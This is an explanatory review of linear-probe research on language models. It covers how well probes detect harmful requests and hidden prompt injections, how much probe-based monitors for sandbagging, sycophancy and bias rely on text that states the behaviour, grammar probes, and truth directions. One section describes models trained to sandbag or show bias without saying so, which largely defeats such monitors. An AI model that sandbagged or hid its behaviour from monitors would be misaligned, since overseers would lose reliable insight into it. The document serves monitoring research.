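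The evidence that the probes respond to trigger words is less clear. They flagged 40–80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which use alarming words in questions such as how to kill a Python process. Wang and colleagues attribute these false alarms to the vocabulary, but sentence form could also have caused them, as it did for the rewrites.

### What the models answer when asked

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models whether each prompt was malicious. The models answered correctly for 96.5–99.8% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts and at least 99.8% of the Alpaca and Dolly prompts. Unlike the probes, the models were not fitted to one dataset's phrasing, so their success is better evidence that they can recognise harmful requests. But Wang and colleagues asked only about the original prompts, not the harmless rewrites that fooled the probes. The models' answers could also rest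 partly on vocabulary.

Because a language model ends in a linear classifier over tokens, its choice between "Yes" and "No" depends on a single direction in the final vector, the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. When the prompt includes a question about whether the request is harmful, this direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, which is strong evidence that the distinction can be linear. But the question also changes the activations, and without it the model may not compute the same judgement at the last token.

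In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) steered the model while asking it whether a prompt could cause harm. They computed one direction at the last token of the user's instruction, as the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions. They computed another at the end of the chat template, where activations grouped mainly by whether the model refused. They then appended the question about harm to harmless instructions, such as one about killing the lights in a room.

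Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to an affirmative one, while steering along the refusal direction still produced "No". This suggests that the models use something in the harmfulness direction to judge a request. Wang and colleagues probed the last token. If their prompts included a chat template, which they don't specify, refusal may have been easier to detect than harmfulness at that position.

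Instructing the model to classify its input can also improve a probe. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, trained probes on a mixture of 13 benchmarks, holding out each in turn for testing. In Llama-3.1-8B, the instruction raised the AUROC on HarmBench from 0.81 to 0.91. Over nine datasets, the average gain was 3.8 points when the instruction named the classes "malicious" and "benign", and 3.6 points when it called them only "A" and "B", so the probe doesn't seem to be simply reading the model's answer to a question about harm. In Qwen3.5-9B, where the probe was already strong without the instruction, naming the real classes added only 0.6 points.

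Even without the added instruction, David and Fomin's probes reached an AUROC of 0.81. Wang and colleagues report complete failure on the same dataset and model family, with probes on Llama-3.1-8B that detected 7.5% or 29% of HarmBench. David and Fomin trained on many more datasets, but they also measured AUROC rather than the share of harmful requests detected.

### A shifted threshold or a lost ranking

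Accuracy on a dataset with only one class can fall because the probe no longer scores harmful prompts above harmless ones, or because all the scores have moved relative to the threshold even though the probe still ranks the prompts correctly. AUROC distinguishes the two cases because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

Suppose that a probe's scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each class, with a mean of 2 for harmful prompts and −2 for harmless ones. With a threshold of 0, the probe detects 97.7% of harmful prompts. Its AUROC is 0.998. The table shows two ways detection could fall to 15.9% on new data.

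| Invented example | Mean, harmful | Mean, harmless | Harmful prompts detected | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | 2 | −2 | 97.7% | 0.998 |
| All scores fall by 3 | −1 | −5 | 15.9% | 0.998 |
| Only harmful scores fall by 3 | −1 | −2 | 15.9% | 0.760 |

A new threshold fully restores a probe's performance if all its scores fall by the same amount, but no threshold can do so if only the scores for harmful prompts fall. A test set containing only harmful prompts gives the same accuracy in both cases. Such sets are common. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a comparison of classifiers for malicious prompts, used 17 datasets and describes six of them as entirely malicious and five as entirely benign.

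Wang and colleagues don't report AUROC on the new datasets, but their results limit what it could be. Suppose that a probe flags a share t of the harmful prompts and a share f of the harmless ones. Every pair in which it flags only the harmful prompt is ranked correctly, and every pair in which it flags only the harmless prompt is ranked wrongly, so

t(1 − f) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − f(1 − t)

For Llama-3.1-8B trained on BeaverTailsEval, t is 0.29 on HarmBench and f is 0.14 on Dolly, so the AUROC for separating these two datasets must lie between 0.25 and 0.90. Across all 14 combinations, the upper limit is between 0.83 and 0.95. The probes therefore lost some ability to rank, at least against Dolly, but the loss could be anywhere from moderate to large enough to make the ranking worse than chance.

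Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, measured both effects. For each of five models, Schwarz computed the difference between the averages for 100 AdvBench requests and 100 Alpaca requests, then set the threshold to detect about 95% of another 100 harmful requests. The main test used 70 pairs of requests on the same topic, one asking for a harmful action and the other for legitimate work. For instance, a request to deploy malware and a request to analyse it during an authorised investigation share much of their vocabulary.

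AUROC was at least 0.996 on AdvBench and the harmless half of XSTest, but fell to 0.70–0.86 on the matched pairs. At the original threshold, the probes detected 94–100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69–99% of the harmless ones. A new threshold, chosen on some of the pairs and tested on the others, still gave an average error of 23–33% over the two classes. The best threshold had therefore shifted, and the probes also ranked harmful requests above harmless ones less reliably.

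Logistic regression on the same activations ranked the pairs slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.80–0.89, but its threshold failed in the opposite direction. Logistic regression and the two kinds of nonlinear classifier that Schwarz tried flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests but detected only 20–67% of the harmful ones. If Schwarz had tested only harmful requests, the difference of averages would have looked excellent and logistic regression poor, even though logistic regression ranked the pairs better.

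These probes also flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 40–80% for Wang and colleagues' probes. The studies used different training data, pooling rules and thresholds, so it's unclear which of these made the difference. But linear probes for harm evidently don't have to raise false alarms over alarming vocabulary.

Schwarz's word-count classifiers scored 0.98–0.99 on the broad data but 0.54–0.57 on the pairs. The probes scored 0.70–0.86 on the pairs, so they transferred something that word counts missed. Some of that could still be familiarity with synonyms, which a word-count classifier trained on 200 requests has little chance to learn.

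### Changing the training contrast

Wang and colleagues trained their probes without hard negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues included such examples when they trained the Gemini probes. Without them, a probe could rely on topic, vocabulary or sentence form and make no more errors in training. We would expect that probe to fail on harmless rewrites even if the model also represents harm linearly. The experiments are therefore better evidence against training without hard negatives than against linear probes in general.

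Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, which pairs harmless questions with harmful ones that share their alarming words. The probes were trained on four base models, using the average of the last eight tokens' vectors. On types of question left out of training, they reached an AUROC of 0.88–0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. This is evidence that the probes rely on more than the alarming words.

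The probes' lead over the text classifier was less consistent on OR-Bench, a separate collection of toxic requests and harmless ones that sound harmful. The probes scored 0.67–0.84 there, and the text classifier scored 0.64. At the default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions but 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful requests in XSTest caught only 19–34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench. Accuracy on the toxic requests alone would therefore have greatly exaggerated how much worse the probes became at ranking toxic requests above harmless ones.

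Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, isolated the effect of the training data by changing the data and keeping the classifier the same. Their probes detect instructions that an attacker has hidden in material a model reads, such as an email or a web page. In the usual data, these instructions appear at predictable points and lengthen the text, so a classifier given only position and length scores an AUROC of 0.91–0.98. Kale and Vishwanath added the same conversations without the attack, harmless notices formatted like attacks, and attacks without that formatting.

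| Median over six models in Kale and Vishwanath | Usual data, familiar applications | With matched examples, familiar applications | Usual data, new applications | With matched examples, new applications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC, attack against same conversation without it | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| False alarms, conversation without the attack | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| False alarms, harmless notice formatted like an attack | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
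| Attacks without the formatting detected | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |

In familiar applications, the new examples reduced false alarms and improved the ranking. In new applications, false alarms also fell sharply, but the ranking against conversations without the attack barely changed, and the probes missed more of the unformatted attacks. Much of the apparent improvement in new applications is therefore a shift in the threshold. Hard negatives clearly help, but their benefit may not fully carry over to new applications.

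Success after matched training doesn't prove that a probe reads meaning either. Linear and nonlinear classifiers that Schwarz trained on the matched pairs reached an AUROC of 0.98–0.995 on held-out pairs and 0.93–0.98 on two other collections of pairs. But classifiers based on word counts, trained on the same pairs, reached about 0.95, probably because harmful actions and legitimate work involve different verbs even when the topic is the same.

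### When no text states the behaviour

The evidence that a request is harmful is in the prompt, but some behaviours that monitors are meant to detect may never appear in words, which makes them harder to detect. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) tested probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. In these tests, a system prompt or the model's written reasoning often stated the behaviour, and filtering out such text reduced AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

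The researchers also trained separate models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. For bias, AUROC was 0.58 in these models, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging, it was 0.51, compared with 0.89, which means the probe ranked examples almost at random in the separately trained models. A shifted threshold can't explain these drops.

The filtering results are more direct evidence that the probes relied on text, because the comparison with the specially trained models changes both the text and the model. Training may have altered how the model represents the behaviour. A probe fitted directly to examples of unspoken sandbagging could show whether the activations contain a linear signal that the original probe missed.

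## Grammar probes and grammatical performance in 32 models

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested whether models are better at grammar when probes can read grammar from them more accurately. They measured how well probes could recover sentence structure from 32 open-weight models, and how often each model preferred a grammatical English sentence to an ungrammatical one. The two scores were only weakly correlated. This is good evidence that probe accuracy is a poor guide to grammatical performance, although 32 models are too few to show that the two are unrelated.

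### Reading a sentence tree from activations

The 32 models have between 14 million and 8 billion parameters. Twenty-one predict the next token, like GPT-2 and Llama. Seven process the whole sentence in both directions, like RoBERTa, and four are versions of T5, which combines the two designs.

The main probe is the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019. It recovers a dependency tree, which links each word except the root to the word it depends on. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the subject "prints" links directly to "aggravate", four positions away. "Vase" is next to the verb but two links away from it, through "prints".

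The probe learns a matrix B that turns distances between activations into distances in the tree:

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

The probe is a linear map, not a classifier. The researchers turn its predicted distances into a tree by choosing the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. The score is the share of correct links. If the probe attached "aggravate" to "vase" instead of "prints" but got every other link right, it would score 5 out of 6.

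Agarwal and colleagues also trained two variants of the probe. One rotates the activations and rescales each dimension. The other predicts which word each word depends on, so it must also get the direction of each link right.

They trained the probes on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, using an automatic parser's trees as the correct answers. Before training, they subtracted each word's starting vector from its activations to reduce the influence of word meaning. They trained the structural probe and the head-word probe, which predicts direction, at every layer and kept the layer with the best Penn Treebank score. For most models, that layer was in the first half of the network. To save compute, they trained the rotated probe only at the structural probe's best layer.

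### Minimal pairs

For grammatical performance, they used BLiMP, a 2020 benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The two sentences in a pair differ minimally, and only one is grammatical:

- The prints of every vase aggravate Nina.
- The prints of every vase aggravates Nina.

A model gets the pair right if it assigns the first sentence a higher probability than the second. For a model that predicts the next token, a sentence's log probability is the sum of log p(word | earlier words) over its words. The two sentences are identical up to the verb, so only the verb and the words after it affect the result.

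A sentence's probability also depends on its meaning and how common its words are, so it is a poor measure of grammaticality for unrelated sentences. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues explain in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) why it still works within minimal pairs, where the meaning stays nearly constant. Their tests on 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese supported this account, including its prediction that probability would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they weren't paired.

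### The correlations

Agarwal and colleagues regressed each model's BLiMP accuracy on its probe score for the grammatical sentences. For the structural probe, the slope was 0.133 (p = 0.117), so models whose probe scored 10 points higher scored about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP, on average. The slope was 0.127 for the rotated probe (p = 0.157) and 0.000 for the head-word probe (p = 0.998).

They also trained a control probe to predict how far apart two words are in GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, using only pairs with the same part of speech. This task requires no information about sentence structure, so it shows how much of a correlation the general quality of a model's activations could explain.

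The table gives results for the structural probe and the control. The correlations are calculated from the published fit statistics, and the p-values for individual phenomena are corrected for testing 13 of them.

| BLiMP tests in Agarwal and colleagues | Slope, structural probe | Correlation, structural probe | p-value | Correlation, control probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 67 sets | 0.133 | 0.28 | 0.117 | 0.25 |
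| Anaphor agreement ("themselves" or "itself") | 0.165 | 0.54 | 0.019 | 0.19 |
| Binding (what "himself" can refer to) | 0.398 | 0.45 | 0.106 | 0.15 |
| Words like "ever" that need a negative context | 0.408 | 0.44 | 0.121 | 0.10 |
| Island effects (limits on forming questions) | 0.483 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Filler-gap dependencies ("what" and its verb) | −0.028 | −0.02 | 1.0 | −0.13 |
| Irregular forms ("broke" or "broken") | −0.046 | −0.06 | 1.0 | 0.57 |
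| Subject-verb agreement | −0.108 | −0.20 | 1.0 | −0.42 |
| Selection (which nouns suit a verb) | −0.249 | −0.39 | 0.242 | −0.44 |
| Ellipsis (leaving words out) | −0.421 | −0.46 | 0.106 | −0.12 |

Over the whole benchmark, the structural probe predicted grammatical performance about as well as the control. When the regression included both, the structural probe's slope fell to 0.109 (p = 0.214).

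Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probing doesn't predict performance at all, which goes beyond the evidence. With 32 models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.28 runs from about −0.07 to 0.57. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of this size would have only about a 38% chance of producing a significant result. The effective sample is also smaller than 32, because four sizes of GPT-2 or Pythia are not independent cases.

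The results look inconsistent across phenomena. Without the correction, five of the 13 correlations would be significant at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. Three of the five are positive and two are negative. The negative ones are for ellipsis and selection, where models with more readable trees tended to do worse.

Three of the 32 models are ELECTRA discriminators, which learn to spot replaced words and don't output word probabilities. For every model that isn't a next-token predictor, Agarwal and colleagues used the pseudo-log-likelihood, which hides each token in turn and adds up the log probabilities of the hidden tokens. They don't say where these probabilities came from for the ELECTRA discriminators. If they came from an untrained output layer, their BLiMP accuracy would be close to chance, and three such points among 32 could noticeably change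 a correlation.

### The exception for anaphor agreement

Anaphor agreement was the only phenomenon with a significant correlation after correction, for both the structural probe and the rotated one (p = 0.002). The head-word probe had no significant correlation for it. Adding the control barely changed the structural probe's slope, so general quality, as the control measures it, doesn't explain the result.

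Agarwal and colleagues still suspect a coincidence, because their control probe predicted accuracy on irregular forms (p = 0.009) even though it doesn't measure sentence structure. That comparison isn't fully convincing, because choosing between "broke" and "broken" depends partly on word-level information, and the control measures how easily that information can be read. The control's correlation with accuracy may therefore be real.

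A better reason for caution is that anaphor agreement is easy. In a later study that used average probability per token, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B all got 98–99% of these pairs right. If most of the 32 models also score near 100%, a few low-scoring models could produce most of the correlation.

### Single links and single sentences

A tree score covers every link in a sentence, but agreement in the example depends mainly on the link between "prints" and "aggravate". Agarwal and colleagues therefore checked the critical link in four difficult sets, two on subject-verb agreement and two on filler-gap dependencies. In three of the four sets, for most models, whether the probe found the link matched whether the model got the pair right in only 40–60% of cases.

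That is roughly what unrelated outcomes would give. If the probe finds the link in 70% of sentences and the model gets 60% of pairs right, independently of each other, the outcomes match in

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%

of cases. However, the match rate is a blunt measure. With success rates of 90% and 50%, it could never exceed 60%, however closely the two were related. Comparing the model's accuracy on sentences where the probe found the link with its accuracy on the rest would be more informative.

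They also compared tree scores between the pairs each model got right and the pairs it got wrong. In 41 of the 67 sets, no model had significantly higher tree scores for the pairs it got right. Only eight sets showed this difference in at least five models. Some of these tests had little chance of detecting a difference, since a model that gets 98% of a set right leaves only 20 wrong pairs to compare.

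### Why a readable tree might not predict performance

The probe may recover the tree from word patterns, a possibility that none of the controls rules out. Adjacent words are often directly linked, and parts of speech narrow down the remaining links. Subtracting the starting vectors removes only each word's direct contribution, because later layers also add information about the word and its neighbours. Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, cite an experiment by Maudslay and Cotterell in which parsing scores dropped significantly on grammatical sentences that made no sense. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, scores on BLiMP were in a similar range to those on newspaper text, even though BLiMP sentences can describe unlikely things, such as vases whose prints aggravate people. This is some evidence against a heavy reliance on meaning,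 but BLiMP's template sentences are also simpler than newspaper sentences.

The model may also use a different encoding. To choose "aggravate", the model needs information at the verb that the subject is plural, and attention could carry that information there without a full tree. All three probes test for the same kind of dependency tree, and their scores correlate across models, so the weak result doesn't come from a quirk in how one probe was trained. But the probes can't detect an encoding that isn't a tree, and the study didn't alter any activations to see what the models use.

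A third possibility is that the scores vary too little between models. A slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads, so here the spread of BLiMP scores was 0.133 / 0.28, or about half that of the structural probe's scores. The narrow range is therefore more of a problem for the grammar test than for the probe. A narrow range lowers a correlation. If u is the spread in the sample divided by the spread in a wider population, a correlation of r in that population shrinks to

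ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.6 and u = 0.5, this gives a correlation of 0.35, which is barely significant with 32 models. Early training checkpoints would widen the range, but the study used only finished models.

Finally, the probe and the test may measure different knowledge. A tree shows that "prints" is the subject, but not that it is plural or that plural subjects take "aggravate". In the critical-link test, narrowing the tree score to the relevant link didn't help, so it's less likely that the score is just too broad. But that test doesn't address knowledge that no link contains. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review that includes 147 probing studies, also found that reported probe accuracy was higher for parts of speech and agreement than for hierarchical structure and argument structure.

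The controls therefore do not rule out any of the four explanations. However, differences in the general quality of activations are unlikely to have masked a strong link, because adding the control probe to the regression revealed none.

### Probes for grammaticality itself

Two studies from 2026 used probes that predict whether a whole sentence is grammatical, which is closer to the grammar test than recovering its syntax tree.

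Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, found that probe success rose clearly with model size. They tested 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, reading the final layer at the punctuation mark that ends the sentence. Their probe was the difference between the average activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook. They applied it to each set of sentences in BLiMP and counted it as successful if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by a significant margin of at least 5 points. The probe succeeded on 13.4% of the sets for the smallest model, Pythia-14M, and 94.0% for the largest, Qwen3-14B.

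Li and Kim's controls are strong. Probes trained on one grammatical phenomenon often worked on others. Probes applied to the token just before a sentence became ungrammatical detected no error, as expected. Li and Kim also trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points on average in any model, so the probes weren't simply detecting probability.

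Larger models tend to be better at many things, so size could raise both probe accuracy and grammatical performance without one depending on the other. They also didn't improve at the same rate. On BLiMP pairs, the probe scored up to 13.4 points lower than the model's own probabilities in small models and up to 6.9 points higher in large ones. Li and Kim acknowledge that they haven't connected the probe's direction to representations of sentence structure.

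In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regressions on ordinary sentences and on copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. They chose the best layer on held-out sentences of the same kind, then tested the probes on BLiMP's sentence pairs. In all six models, the probe was at least as accurate as comparing the sentences' probabilities, and usually more accurate.

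| BLiMP pairs judged correctly in Wang and colleagues | By probability per token | By the probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-3-7B | 79–80% | 80–81% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 84–85% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 77–78% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 75% | 86–87% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 75% | 88% |

This is strong evidence that the activations contain usable information about grammaticality. But the two columns rank the models in almost opposite order, with a correlation of about −0.9. A researcher who used these probes to choose the model with the best grammatical preferences would have picked one of the two worst. Even so, six models are too few to establish a negative relationship, and averaging over tokens may affect some models' scores more than others.

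The gap also depends on the phenomenon. On argument structure, the probes got 79–85% of pairs right and probability got 65–73%, but on ellipsis, probability got 82–89% and the probes got 71–78%. Wang and colleagues found a modest correlation of 0.23 to 0.31 between the two scores for individual BLiMP sentences. A model can evidently hold information about grammaticality that has little effect on which sentence it gives the higher probability.

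### Comparing two models or two layers

Suppose that a researcher knows only the structural probe's score for two models and guesses that the one with the higher score is better at grammar. If the scores are roughly normally distributed with correlation r, the guess is right with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

At r = 0.28, the probability that the model with the higher probe accuracy in a pair is also better at grammar is 59%, compared with 50% by chance. Even at the top of the confidence interval, the probability is only 69%. A difference in probe accuracy between two models therefore does not measure a difference in ability, and running the minimal pairs directly takes less work than training a probe at every layer.

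The inference also fails between two layers of the same model, because the model has only one BLiMP score, while its probe accuracy can vary widely with depth. In the 3-billion-parameter T5, most layers had low tree scores, but layer 13 scored above 70%. Accuracy may drop after the best layer because later layers have already used the structure to choose a verb form, so a drop doesn't mean that the model has become worse at grammar.

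Comparing what two layers contribute would require an intervention, such as erasure, at each layer. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Tucker and colleagues tried to erase the information a probe had identified. The intervention could change behaviour in predictable ways, but the effects weren't consistent across models or probes.

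## Truth and a synthetic grammar, where separability is tied to computation

Agarwal and colleagues' probes could recover sentence trees, but their scores were hard to interpret because nobody knows which steps a language model takes to choose a verb form. Parley (2026) avoided this difficulty in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* by training transformers on an invented grammar, for which a known algorithm gives the best possible predictions. The results for truth are more relevant to real systems because they come partly from large language models and include interventions, but there is no correct algorithm for truth to compare them with.

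### Hidden variables in an invented grammar

The grammar has four levels, with eight symbols at each. To write a sentence, a program picks a top-level symbol at random and replaces it with two or three symbols from the next level down. It then replaces each new symbol in the same way until it reaches the bottom level. The bottom-level symbols are the tokens, so a sentence has between 8 and 27 of them. The higher symbols are hidden variables that shape the sentence without appearing in it, like "noun phrase" or "clause" in English.

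Each symbol above the bottom level has 2 rules for splitting into a pair and 16 for splitting into a triple, all drawn at random when the grammar is created. No pair or triple belongs to more than one symbol, so anyone who knows the rules and where a group of tokens begins and ends can name the symbol that produced it. Finding those boundaries is difficult because nothing marks them and a quarter of all possible pairs and triples are grammatical. The tokens "a b c" might be a triple, or "b c" might be a pair that follows a group ending in "a".

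Parley trained small transformers to predict the last token of a sentence from the tokens before it. There are more than 10^16 sentences made only of triples, all 27 tokens long, so a model can't succeed by memorising them.

### The inside-outside algorithm

The best possible prediction comes from the inside-outside algorithm, which dates from 1979. It has three steps:

1. **Inside pass.** For every stretch of tokens and every hidden symbol, calculate the probability that the symbol would produce exactly that stretch. Start with single tokens, combine the results for short groups, and continue up to longer ones.
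2. **Outside pass.** Work back down from the top. For every stretch and symbol, calculate the probability of the rest of the sentence if that symbol covers the stretch. This rules out groupings that look possible locally but don't fit into any complete sentence.
3. **Prediction.** Take the outside value O(z) of each possible last token z and divide it by the total:

P(last token = z | earlier tokens) = O(z) / Σ O(z′)

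For sentences made only of triples, Parley also calculated how much each level of rules should help. Let N_k be the average number of candidates for the last token that remain when a model knows the lowest k levels of rules. With v = 8 symbols per level and m = 16 triples per symbol, N_1 is approximately 2 (a quarter of the eight tokens), and then

N_k = 1 + (v − 1)(m N_(k−1) − 1) / (v³ − 1)

The 1 stands for the correct token. Each of the other seven remains a candidate only if the triple it would complete belongs to a parent symbol that is still possible. By this approximation, about N_k = 2, 1.4 and 1.3 candidates remain after k = 1, 2 and 3 levels. The expected loss is ln N_k, or about 0.69, 0.35 and 0.26, compared with ln 8 = 2.08 for guessing.

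### A layer for each level of the grammar

When Parley trained a three-layer transformer on sentences made only of triples, its test loss fell in stages, with plateaus near the calculated values. Parley then froze the model at each stage and fitted linear probes at every layer to predict the missing token from the final position. A linear probe after the k-th layer already reached the loss expected at the k-th stage. In a model that had learned two levels of rules, for example, the probe reached the two-level loss after the second layer.

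This curve is much easier to interpret than most because the correct algorithm is known, whereas the computation behind a rise is usually unknown. A loss of about 0.35 corresponds to combining two levels of rules, and Parley could calculate that value without looking at the activations. There are also few possible confounds, since all the test sentences have the same length and come from the same eight tokens, so a probe can't use topic, register or dataset origin.

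But layers match levels one to one only when every training sentence has the same tree shape. When Parley trained models on sentences that mixed pairs and triples, with 1,872 possible tree shapes, a three-layer model failed to reach the best possible loss even after about ten million training steps. Parley conjectures that four layers are the minimum.

Six- and twelve-layer models did solve the harder task, and their computation had two parts. Parley probed for three hidden symbols, which covered tokens 22–24, tokens 19–21 and the first nine tokens. Each probe read the last token of its group, the earliest position at which the model has seen the whole group. Accuracy for these symbols levelled off by the middle layer, while accuracy for the missing token, probed at the final position, kept improving through the second half of the network. This order is what we would expect from the algorithm,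 which first identifies the groups and then uses them to narrow down the answer.

Accuracy for a hidden symbol rises and then plateaus, much as Raimondi and Gabbrielli found for exam questions. Parley's plateau alone would be equally weak evidence that later layers use the symbol. It is informative because the second curve shows the prediction improving in just the layers where the algorithm would use the symbol.

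Probing the model at different points in training provides a further control. The symbol for tokens 22–24 became readable first, when the model learned to tell a genuine final triple from an accidental one. The symbol for the first nine tokens became readable last, when the model learned the top level of rules. The sentences and the type of probe were the same each time, so if the probes had relied on a surface feature of the text, they could have read the symbols from the start.

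Both networks learned the same grammar, but the middle is layer 3 in one and layer 6 in the other, so even in this setting the layer number isn't a property of the hidden symbol.

Parley did not alter any activations, so the study can't show that the model needs these representations. A different algorithm could also produce the same probabilities. But the grammar would let a researcher test whether the model needs them and predict the size of the effect in advance, which few experiments on natural language allow. If the researcher erased the top-level symbols at the middle layer and the model depended on them, its loss should rise to about the two-level value.

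### Why a model would learn to separate true from false

There is no comparable grammar for truth, but *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) derived a mechanism by which a small transformer learns to separate true statements from false ones. The paper starts from the "truth co-occurrence hypothesis" that false statements tend to appear near other false statements. If a text has just claimed that the moon landing was a hoax, "flat" is more likely to finish a sentence about the shape of the Earth. A model that tracks whether a text is truthful can therefore predict its next words better.

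They calculated the benefit for invented texts that consist of a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, such as "France Paris Italy Rome". In a share ρ of the texts, both attributes are correct. In the rest, both are random. If there are very many possible attributes, knowing which kind of text it is reduces the loss on the last word by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits

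The benefit is 1 bit when half the texts are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

To test the hypothesis on real text, Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event was certain to have happened. Two events from the same article were both "certain-false" about twice as often as they would be if labels were independent. This is weak support, because the label records whether the event happened, not whether the statement about it is true. "The minister did not resign" may well be a true statement about an event that didn't happen, so the finding may only mean that denials tend to cluster. The hypothesis is still plausible, since some authors and websites are much less reliable than others.

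### How the small model does it

The small model has one attention layer, which averages contributions from the tokens so far, followed by a normalisation step. Write e for a token's input vector, u for its output vector, and g(x) for the correct attribute of subject x. After training, the contributions of a subject x and an attribute y are roughly

from x: −α₁ e(x) + β₁ u(g(x))

from y: α₂ e(g⁻¹(y)) − β₂ u(y)

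where g⁻¹(y) is the subject that y belongs to, and α₁, α₂, β₁ and β₂ are positive numbers. "France" therefore adds a prediction of "Paris" and subtracts itself, while "Paris" adds "France" and subtracts the prediction of "Paris". For a matching pair, the terms cancel, completely if the coefficients are equal. For "France Rome", all four terms remain, so the vector is longer.

A linear probe can't use this difference yet. The contributions simply add up, so the vectors for "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" have the same sum as those for "France Rome" and "Italy Paris". The two true pairs therefore have the same midpoint as the two false pairs, so no hyperplane can separate the true pairs from the false ones.

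Normalisation makes the classes separable by dividing each vector by its length. Suppose that all four coefficients are 1. At the attribute's position, the vector includes the token's own embedding and a position vector, each of length 1, so its squared length is 2 for a true pair, and a mismatch increases this to 3. After normalisation, the component along the position vector is 1/√2 = 0.71 for true pairs and 1/√3 = 0.58 for false ones, so a threshold between these values separates them perfectly. The separation comes from a nonlinear step, as the theorem by Wei and colleagues requires.

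The same scaling amplifies the remaining terms after a true pair, so the model's prediction of the next attribute becomes more confident than it does after a false pair, where confidence falls. In this model, the step that makes truth linearly separable also improves the prediction, so separability has a known function.

### Two phases of training

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a one-layer model, including its embeddings and attention. The data had 512 subjects, and 99% of the texts were true. The model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches. By then, it gave the correct attribute a probability close to 1 even after a false pair, where the next attribute would be random. Linear separability appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the model's confidence after false pairs fell, as the mechanism predicts.

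Probe accuracy across the model's few steps also fits the idea that separability is tied to computation. At the embeddings and after attention, probes did no better than always guessing the more common class, and they succeeded only after normalisation.

In four of five training runs with three-layer models, the separation formed at the first attribute in the first layer, and the second layer copied it to the second subject. A probe at the second subject would show a sudden rise in accuracy at layer 2, although the model had done the comparison one layer earlier at another token.

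Small transformers with MLPs, trained on factual sentences in English, went through the same two phases. The sentences still came in pairs that were either both true or both false, so the result is not evidence that ordinary text produces the effect.

### Truth during the training of Pythia-6.9B

Ravfogel and colleagues tested saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, a model trained on web text, on sequences of four factual statements in which the first three were either all true or all false. They used a linear probe to distinguish the two contexts. They also measured how often the model completed the final statement correctly, and how much greater its uncertainty about the last token, measured by entropy, was after false context than after true context.

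| Training step | Correct completions | Extra uncertainty after false context | Probe AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.001 | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.421 | 0.802 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

All three measures rise together, so the two phases overlap much more than in the small models. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this happens because Pythia keeps encountering new facts during training. Before training, the AUROC is 0.383 instead of the expected 0.5, which suggests that the probe scores are noisy and that small differences between later versions mean little. But the overall rise is large, and the untrained network is a useful control because the probe should have had some success on it if surface features of the text were enough.

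In Pythia, the truth signal emerges gradually across layers, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates it. They mention this in one sentence and don't publish the curve. The small model therefore shows one way a truth direction can arise, but its mechanism doesn't seem to explain the depth curve of a large model. If Pythia retrieves different facts at different layers, each statement could even become separable suddenly while average accuracy climbs slowly.

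### Interventions along a truth direction

The best-known evidence that language models use a truth direction comes from *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). Marks and Tegmark trained probes on simple factual statements and located a small group of hidden states that seemed to encode whether a statement was true. When they shifted these states along the probe's direction, the models treated false statements in the prompt as true. Shifting them the opposite way made the models treat true statements as false.

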